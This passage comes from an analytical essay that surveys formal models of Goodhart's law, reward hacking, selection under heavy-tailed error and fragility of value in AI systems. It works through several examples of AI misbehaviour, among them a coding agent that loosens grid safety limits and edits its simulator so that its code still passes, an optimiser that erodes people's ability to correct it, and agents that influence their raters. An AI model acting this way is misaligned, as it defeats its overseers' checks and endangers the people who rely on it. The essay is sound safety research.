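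Actual Balance is more plausible than compactness, but it already assumes much of the conclusion. If losing all diversity would outweigh every possible gain elsewhere, the only remaining question is whether an optimiser would go that far. Theorem 1 implies that it would if it ran to the end, but gives no estimate of how long that would take.

### Holding attributes fixed and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. In one, the robot must leave every unnamed attribute unchanged, so any rise in a suitable proxy is also a rise in utility. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6.4, however, the chronological feed has almost no attention left to use, and utility would rise by only about 0.01. The remedy works much better when more attention is unused. From (3, 3, 4, 4), the robot could raise both named attributes to 5.8, increasing utility from 14 to 19.7. In either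 case, it would have to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult.

The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the robot can raise its proxy by any means, because it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers attributes missing from the proxy only as much as it must to raise those the proxy includes.

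People then need to know each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommender example, this is 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is about 0.17 for ad revenue and 0.08 for diversity. If people name the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot will raise utility as long as those attributes stay the most sensitive. In the example, this lasts until all four attributes equal 5, when people should stop the robot.

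The guarantee holds only if people revise the proxy often enough for the robot's speed. If the robot moves the world by at most ε a day and people revise the proxy every δ days, the world moves by at most ε × δ between revisions, and a move of that size must not take it outside the region where the current proxy is safe. If the robot becomes ten times faster, people must revise the proxy ten times as often. This bears on step 4, the claim that people do not correct the proxy in time.

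Combining the remedies gives the best result. In each round, people name the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Starting from the chronological feed, the first round trades diversity for ad revenue until both are about 5, and the second does the same with well-being and engagement quality, which reaches the optimum of 20. But somebody has to measure diversity and well-being along the way, and the designers left those out because they were hard to measure. Neth raises this objection and adds that finding the sensitivities requires measuring true utility, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

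Neth suggests a less demanding rule, under which people run the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. They need to know only whether life is getting better or worse, but even this can be hard to tell. Harm may arrive late, or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. Someone who checked the recommender only at the first and fourth rows of the table would find utility unchanged at 18.8 and see no reason to stop. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, likewise consider it unclear whether people could easily avoid the kind of scenario Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

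Both kinds of revision also require that the robot does not hinder people from changing its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement but do not derive it, and their Theorem 1 gives a reason to worry about it. People's ability to correct the system could be one of the unnamed attributes. If preserving that ability takes resources that would otherwise raise the proxy, as human review takes time and money, the theorem implies that optimising an unchanged proxy will drive the ability to its minimum. The model comes closest to step 5 here, but it does not show that human influence actually competes for resources in this way.

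### When raising one reward can never lower another

The guarantee of harm in Theorem 2 depends on limited resources and on trades that eventually stop being worthwhile. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) drops those assumptions and studies when a gain on the proxy can be a loss on the goal. Let V₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and V₂(π) its average total under another. The two functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with V₁(π) < V₁(π′) but V₂(π) > V₂(π′). If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and improving the score on one can never reduce the score on the other.

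"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one missing room can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are really worth twice as much.

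A proxy can also fail when it counts every room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally is safe. But the same proxy is hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are really worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe cases depend on the robot cleaning whole rooms with certainty. If the robot can act at random, a worse policy can score higher than a better one on the proxy that omits only the kitchen. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

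Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it treats all policies as equally good. This still holds if the system is limited to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy. But if the system is limited to a finite list of policies, then for every reward function there is a different, non-trivial reward function that is safe to optimise in its place.

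A proxy and a goal count as a hackable pair even if they conflict only over some strange behaviour that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues observe that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, yet a low proxy score for doing so would count against the proxy. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out a proxy that is simpler than the goal and safe under any amount of optimisation, but it does not show how much harm to expect.

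*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a reasonable reference policy, such as typical human driving. By this standard, a proxy can misrank many policies and still be worth using. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised for a proxy repaired with feedback cannot do worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is a more modest version of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hoped to get from changing the proxy.

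### Effort that nobody measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that when a job has several parts, workers with incentives shift their effort from the parts that are hard to measure to the parts that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, among N qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. The evaluation covers only K of these qualities, where K < N.

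A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the agent follows the evaluation rather than the designers' real objective. If a quality has a true weight wᵢ and a weight rᵢ in the evaluation, the agent acts as if its weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. If the evaluation omits a quality, rᵢ is zero and the agent gives it a weight of (1 − λ)wᵢ. Wang and Huang's first proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than is optimal, usually puts in less, and always produces less total value than it could have.

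Suppose a coding agent divides 100 units of effort between passing tests, which the evaluation covers, and writing clear code, which it does not. Both have a true weight of 1, the evaluation also gives tests a weight of 1, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split is best and produces a total value of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 and produces 13.4, about 5 per cent less. With λ = 0.9, it splits its effort 99 to 1 and produces 10.9.

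Even 10.9 is much better than the zero the designers would get from an agent that did nothing. Wang and Huang measure the loss against the best possible allocation, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender ended up worse than where it began. The proposition therefore supports step 2, the separation of proxy from goal, but it is no evidence for step 3, because an agent that neglects clear code may still be well worth having.

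Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds at least one quality worth checking, 10 tools involve at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would fall from 91 per cent coverage to 10 per cent. The harm need not grow at the same rate, because many interactions may hardly matter and, as Wang and Huang accept, effort on measured qualities can improve unmeasured ones too. They conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will also start making their work harder to evaluate.

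The loss in their model comes from leaving qualities out, so the result does not carry over to a proxy that includes every quality. A single score that weighted every quality correctly would lead the agent to the best allocation. They therefore overstate the result when they present it as true of any evaluation that gives fewer numbers than there are qualities, including a single overall score.

### Proxies that simplify without omitting

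Neth similarly objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model only one way of simplifying a goal, which is to leave attributes out. Neth still thinks this case is well worth studying because so much is hard to measure. But a proxy can also include every attribute in a cruder form. If true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, people may use x + y instead. The equal reward for every room in the cleaning example is a proxy of this kind.

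Weighting attributes wrongly can do much less harm than leaving some out. Suppose diversity and well-being really count double in the recommender example, so that the chronological feed has a utility of 31.6. Optimising an unweighted sum of all four attributes leads to (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is 30, while optimising only ad revenue and engagement quality leads to a utility of 14.1. Theorem 1 does not apply to the unweighted sum, because the sum leaves out no attribute that the robot could use up. But Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that some proxies are catastrophic even though they rise with every attribute.

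People may also measure something they don't value because it correlates with something they do value, as step counts correlate with health. Neth shows that Theorem 1 covers this case, since its proof doesn't require the goal to rise with the attributes included in the proxy. If health and steps both take time, someone who maximises steps will eventually give up every hour of sleep or physiotherapy that could have been spent walking.

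## Models of selection on an imperfect measure

A proxy can take account of everything people value and still be wrong, because every measurement has some error. The simplest model of this uses the formula from Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, M = G + ξ, where M is an option's measured value, G is its true value and ξ is the error. People, or a program acting for them, look at many options and keep those with the highest M. The smaller the share they keep, the greater the optimisation pressure.

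Some AI systems work this way. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score from a *reward model*, which is trained to predict human ratings. Here M is the predicted rating and G is how good the answer really is. Such selection can be harmless, useless or harmful, depending on how common very large errors are and which options they affect.

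### Selection when errors follow a bell curve

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0, and that their standard deviations are 1 and ε. The correlation between M and G is then ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), and an option that scores m has an expected true value of ρ²m. As with the hiring test, true value keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. If the correlation is 0.9, each extra point on the measure adds 0.81 of a point of expected true value, however high the scores already are. The top 10 per cent of options score 1.95 on average and have an average true value of 1.58. The top 0.1 per cent score 3.74 on average and have an average true value of 3.03.

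However, the measure becomes less useful for comparing the selected options as selection narrows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between M and G among these options falls towards zero, though extremely slowly. They roughly estimate that this matters little until the selected share drops below exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about 12 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and about one in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. Similarly, an employer may be right to require Strathern's upper-second-class degree even when every applicant has one.

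### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's Curse

Decision analysts call the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures.

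*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model systems that test changes to themselves and keep whatever seems to help. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point and the test has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. When the system accepts such a change, the test shows an average gain of about 0.5 points.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law as "Goodhart's Curse". According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a powerful agent that optimises a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates true value, and a wider search will find smaller flaws. Some high scores come from these errors, so an agent can find them just by seeking high scores, without malice or a deliberate search for loopholes.

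Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten and lose an average of about $17, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

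Smith and Winkler propose marking down high estimates in advance, especially uncertain ones, using what is already known about such options. This works if people know which estimates are uncertain. An objection on Arbital is that a wide enough search will also find any mistakes in the correction.

These results support a mild form of step 2 of the argument, that the proxy separates from the goal, because choosing the highest score may still be the best anyone can do. Arbital concedes this for the bell-curve case and adds that nobody had yet convincingly worked out when the curse applies.

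### When large errors are common

Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve. Fewer than one in a hundred of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average are also above 5. Extremes are much more common under a *heavy-tailed* distribution. For example, under a *power law* in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5. If the goal G and the error ξ both follow bell curves, a very high M usually comes from a fairly high G and a fairly high ξ together. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, a very high M usually comes from one enormous error on an ordinary option.

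El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add *benign* for cases where the correlation between the measure and the goal fades but the goal still rises to its maximum. The table gives an example of each. True value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an option picked at random is worth 0.5 on average, and the correlation between measure and true value is 0.9 in every column.

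| Share selected | Bell-curve error (benign) | Exponential error (weak) | Power-law error (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Top 10 per cent | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| One in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The exponential column levels off because an exponential error is *memoryless*, meaning that errors above any given level exceed it by the same amount on average. Raising the threshold further therefore no longer favours better options. With a power law, the average excess is larger at higher levels. Poor options need larger errors than good ones to reach the threshold, so those that reach it tend to exceed it by more. Raising the threshold then removes good options faster than poor ones, until the good ones have almost no advantage left.

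The average score rises down every column, so it gives no sign of which column applies. The correlation doesn't either.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed error is that selecting a smaller share than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top 48 per cent. With 0.99, it is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

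These alarming figures hold only if the error is small, follows a power law and is independent of the goal, and the goal has an upper limit. Even then, the rule gives only an order of magnitude. In the table, it puts the stopping point at about the top half, but narrowing the selection to the top 10 per cent raises true value from 0.74 to 0.89. If the goal also follows a power law, harm starts much later. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it starts at about one option in 4 million, whereas the rule gives one in 256. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure remains an excellent guide even under extreme selection.

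The power-law column shows the rise and fall that step 3 requires, but true value only falls back to about 0.5, which is what people would have got by choosing at random. Whenever the error is independent of the goal, the options that clear a given threshold cannot be worse on average than options in general, because a better option is always at least as likely to clear it as a worse one.

### When the worst options have the largest errors

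Selection can do worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal, as in Arbital's example, where the bad actions had the most uncertain estimates. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a bell-curve error can have this effect if it varies most for options that are worse than average. In one simulation where selection backfired, the measure still ranked options correctly 83 per cent of the time.

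El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case, which they call infinite, where the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The measure's error averages zero and has the same variance for every option, but its tail is heavier for worse options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi look more closely at dependence between the goal and the error. If the two are correlated bell curves and the goal varies more, selection still raises the goal without limit. In their heavy-tailed example, low-value options tend to have the largest errors, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong", so they would classify the power-law column of the table as weak.

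A more accurate measure can even make the outcome worse. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, start with true values that have a standard deviation of 1 and independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2, both following bell curves. Selecting harder then raises true value without limit. Next they remove the error from every option whose true value is below −1 or above 1. Now an ordinary option with a large error reaches a very high score far more often than an outstanding option does, so however hard people select, the average true value approaches 1 and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but even among ordinary options the better ones have an advantage.)

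There are reasons to expect this sort of dependence in practice. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an earlier post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, doubted that error would behave like independent noise. An expert who reads a research proposal usually judges it accurately, but extremely clever manipulation in a proposal would mislead the expert. The error would then be largest for the proposals that are most dangerous to accept.

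El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a milder case, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates how fast tastes drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a high correlation can come from the many mediocre options and be a poor guide to the true value of the option that scores highest.

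Step 3 therefore has two versions. Heavy-tailed error is enough for people to lose what earlier optimisation gained. For them to end up worse off than if they had never optimised, the proxy's largest errors must also be on bad options, and we cannot work out from the mathematics how many real proxies are like that.

### Keeping a model close to where it started

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They hope the reward model is fairly accurate for answers like those the starting model gives. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the new model's answers.

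Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³. If a new model scores above 1,000 on one per cent of its answers, its average score rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. If it instead scores above a million on one answer in 100,000, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The model can achieve a very high average score while almost always behaving as it did before. This doesn't work if the scores follow a bell curve, because extreme scores are then so improbable that the penalty grows faster than the reward.

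In the title of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, "catastrophic" means that the trained model is no more useful than the starting model, not that it does harm. One reader thought a company might find this result reassuring, since it seems to imply that the worst case is no change. Someone replied that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that the starting behaviour of a far more capable model might itself be dangerous.

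Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit if error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed both in random samples and in a search for text with extreme scores, although the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. But other researchers have measured true quality falling as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, which would make the shape of the tail less important than their main theorems suggest.

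A stricter penalty may help if heavy tails appear. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the usual penalty does. They prove that it limits how far the proxy reward can rise for a range of heavy tails, though not for power laws. Because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they tested the penalty by artificially exaggerating a reward model's scores. Under the usual penalty, the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed, whereas under the stricter penalty it typically rose and levelled off.

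### Whether anyone can find the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI always has some error ξ, because training never produces quite the behaviour an objective specifies and no objective fully captures what developers want. Nobody can know how heavy the tail of ξ is, because nobody can write G down. They expect it to be heavy, since a system meant to satisfy complicated human preferences can go wrong in many ways that its objective does not restrict. Because nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, they call for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

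A high correlation and a rising score can both be followed by a collapse, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite test can rule one out beyond the range it covers. For example, a test of the best of 32 answers can't rule out a collapse with the best of 10,000.

But people can check samples of G without writing it down. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses some answers of known quality to estimate how many candidates to choose from before quality falls. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using questions whose answers they could check. In 59 of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. The other six were all in code generation. For one reward model, quality peaked when choosing the higher-scoring of two answers, and for three others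 any selection did worse than picking an answer at random. In these six pairings, a cap on the number of candidates, chosen with half the data, raised the share of correct answers in the other half by about 9 percentage points.

Maier and colleagues are therefore most convincing about goals whose success nobody can check, such as helping Bob work out how he should vote. Even there, heavy-tailed errors alone would only return people to where they started. Their more pessimistic conclusion depends on errors that favour bad options. Such errors are plausible if a system can mislead its judges, but they do not follow from misspecification alone.

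Their remedy, a safety margin, also has a problem. Unless people can locate the breaking point, they can't tell whether a limit is safely short of it or far too strict. It would be more practical to follow Gui and colleagues' advice never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the range tested. Optimisation could then go only as fast as people can check its results, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can safely move only as fast as people revise its proxy.

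Maier and colleagues also argue that unlimited optimisation would lead to irreversible loss of control. This argument relies on a separate premise, that capable agents will tend to seek power and resist correction whatever their objective. Such agents would be hostile AI in the sense used here. The selection models contain only options, scores and true values. They have no variable for people's power to change the measure, so they don't directly support step 5.

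## Models of very capable agents with slightly wrong objectives

The selection models start with a given set of options. A very capable agent could also create options that nobody has thought of, and some AI safety researchers believe that even a small error in its objective would then destroy almost everything people value. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2009 under the name *fragility of value*. For example, an agent whose objective includes nearly everything people want from life, but leaves out their dislike of boredom, might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

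### Missing noses and small errors

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that removing boredom is not a small error. A face without a nose does not look like a face either, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace found almost nothing odd on a website of computer-generated portraits, apart from one face made of neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory leaves out boredom the way a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. AI systems now learn from large amounts of data, so Grace expects their errors to be slight shifts rather than missing parts.

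People's values also differ. If an AI system's values differed from yours only as much as a stranger's do, a future it shaped might be no worse for you than one the stranger shaped.

However, a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent that maximises an objective searches for whatever scores highest. A face detector may give its highest score to a picture that looks nothing like a face, even if the detector is almost always right about photographs.

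The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for fragility, and the closest he found was the extremal form of Goodhart's law. In the huge space of options that a capable agent searches, a slightly wrong objective and the true one may be unrelated. If so, the option that scores highest on the wrong objective will on average be only as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to most people.

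Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two objectives diverge. The argument would also apply to people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices. With unlimited power, however, the first group would fill the universe with happiness, while the second would empty it of anything that could suffer. If every small difference in values had such extreme effects, nearly everyone's ideal future would be worthless to nearly everyone else. Carlsmith thinks many people would create much better futures than that, which would suggest that at least some differences in values do not lead to worthless outcomes, even under strong optimisation.

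### A proxy that passes its test

Grace points out that nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. Cross and colleagues prove that an agent can agree with people about almost every state of the world and still be disastrous.

In Cross and colleagues' model, researchers train an agent and test whether its value function g is close enough to the human value function f. If it is, they deploy the agent, which makes some states of the world more likely and others less likely. Cross and colleagues define an *optimiser* with power k as any rule for changing these probabilities that meets three conditions. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls. As k grows without limit, almost all the probability ends up on states where g is close to its maximum.

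One example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

A value function is *η-catastrophic* if every optimiser that pursues it, from any starting probabilities, brings expected human value down to η or lower in the limit of unlimited power. It is *catastrophic* if human value falls to the lowest possible level.

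Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent disagrees with people about one state in four, so it passes any test that tolerates that much disagreement. Suppose the starting probability is 1 per cent for a crash and 33 per cent for each of the other three states. The Boltzmann optimiser then gives these results.

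| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected agent value | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A weak agent is useful here because it mostly makes the trains go straight more often. Human value peaks when k is about 9, and by k = 30 people would be better off without the agent, as step 3 of the argument requires.

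The railway example belongs to the first of three frameworks, in which the world has a finite number of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass any test that allows disagreement about even one state. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million configurations, so the researchers would have to rule out an error in every one of them.

If people regard many states as perfect, a looser test can exclude every catastrophic value function. But this is partly because the framework caps the value of any state at 1, so an agent can rate a crash as highly as a perfect state but no higher. Cross and colleagues don't count such an agent as catastrophic, since some optimisers would choose the perfect state, even though others would choose the crash.

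In the second framework, the world varies continuously along n dimensions, and the test limits how often f and g may differ by more than a set tolerance. However strict the test, some catastrophic value function passes it. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a narrow spike to f at the state people consider worst, making it the state the agent values most. The spike need not be very narrow if the world has many dimensions. A region half as wide as the world along each of ten dimensions takes up less than 0.1 per cent of the world's volume, so a test on randomly chosen states would rarely sample that region.

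The third framework covers proxies that include every attribute people value but weight the attributes wrongly, which Neth said Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had neglected. An agent with such a proxy will reach a state where it cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. If the set of possible states is bounded, the worst proxy of this kind leads to the state people like least among those where this trade-off is unavoidable. For example, a restaurant agent whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

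In the earlier recommender example, the worst such state has an ad revenue of 10 and nothing else, which gives a utility of 10. Leaving diversity and well-being out of the proxy gave a utility of 14.1, so badly wrong weights can do more harm than omissions. But utility can't go below 10 with this kind of proxy. Cross and colleagues show that a complete catastrophe requires an unusually shaped set of possible states.

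These theorems show that a bad proxy can pass a test, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be good. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. They note that machine learning tends to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them. An agent that approves of crashes in one configuration out of a million would be a strange result of ordinary training. But a simpler mistake could do the same damage if it mattered only in states the test rarely included.

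### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues argue that almost any fixed proxy leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designers put an impractical amount of information into the proxy.

In the model, the designers' true reward r*(o) gives each outcome o a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy reward r̂(o), which the designers choose before the agent learns about the world. The agent then finds out which outcomes each policy would lead to and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

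Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the world or the designers' preferences. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network has such a policy. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

The *primordial value* is the expected true reward when a very capable agent optimises the best reward function anyone could choose with the same lack of knowledge. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random neural network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that the primordial value is close to zero and that V₀ is much higher.

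A catastrophe is any result with an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which lies between the baselines. The threshold can be as high as V₀, so a "catastrophe" could be only slightly worse than having no AI. The word is appropriate only if the threshold is well below V₀.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would be much safer, because it would struggle to get a single change accepted.

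The agent in this story isn't hostile, but it has damaged the simulator, which the company needed in order to notice the problem. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain. If the agent avoids catastrophe, then

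I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b).

Here I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true reward. The designers must supply at least about that many bits, as ratings or written rules. The number p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The number b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that baseline. D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b, which equals a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

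Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). They assume that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, and that 90 per cent of policies lead to safe outcomes, because most policies achieve very little.

The designers can identify one safe outcome with about 10 bits, but the agent will almost certainly be unable to reach it. They therefore need to list around a million safe outcomes, so that the agent can work through the list until it finds one it can reach. For the agent to reach a safe outcome even half the time, the theorem requires about 4 million bits. With only 100,000 bits, the agent reaches a safe outcome at most about 3 per cent of the time, although a policy picked blindly would do so 90 per cent of the time.

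Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures for the coding agent. Each outcome for that agent is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, so they suggest that specifying one could take terabytes and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate depends on how rare safe outcomes are, because the theorem is about the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. If one history in a billion is safe, picking one out takes about 30 bits, however long its full description is. It takes a terabyte only if safe histories are as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. That could be true if nearly all possible histories are meaningless noise, but it is an assumption that does not follow from the theorem.

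The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about similar outcomes. This rules out the kind of learning that Grace finds reassuring. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that each have a single reward, independent of the rewards of other clusters. The same formula holds, but p is now the chance of reaching a cluster.

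They argue that p would still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption seems doubtful for a broad cluster. "The grid stays up" covers a huge number of histories, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If p were close to 1 and one cluster in 1,000 were safe, the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to 4 bits. One can reply that such a broad cluster would also contain histories people would hate, such as one where the agent keeps the grid up by cutting off half the city.

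The disagreement is therefore still the one between Yudkowsky and Grace. The theorem requires little information if AI systems can learn what people want in large chunks, but it may require a great deal if every large chunk contains exceptions that a capable agent would find.

### Whether real objectives stay fixed

Marklund and colleagues fix the proxy in advance, so they assume step 4 of the argument, that people do not correct the proxy in time. They suggest that an agent could do better if it kept learning about the designers' preferences. It could get feedback from the designers as they watch it act, ask about outcomes it was unsure of, or learn from the world around it.

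Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) warn in *Extinction Risks from AI* that constant feedback can become a fixed objective too. If an agent always acts to get good ratings, we can describe it as maximising human approval over the long run. Feedback can help if the agent treats a bad rating as evidence about what people want, since it then has a reason to ask more questions. If it treats the rating as a lost point, it has a reason to influence the raters.

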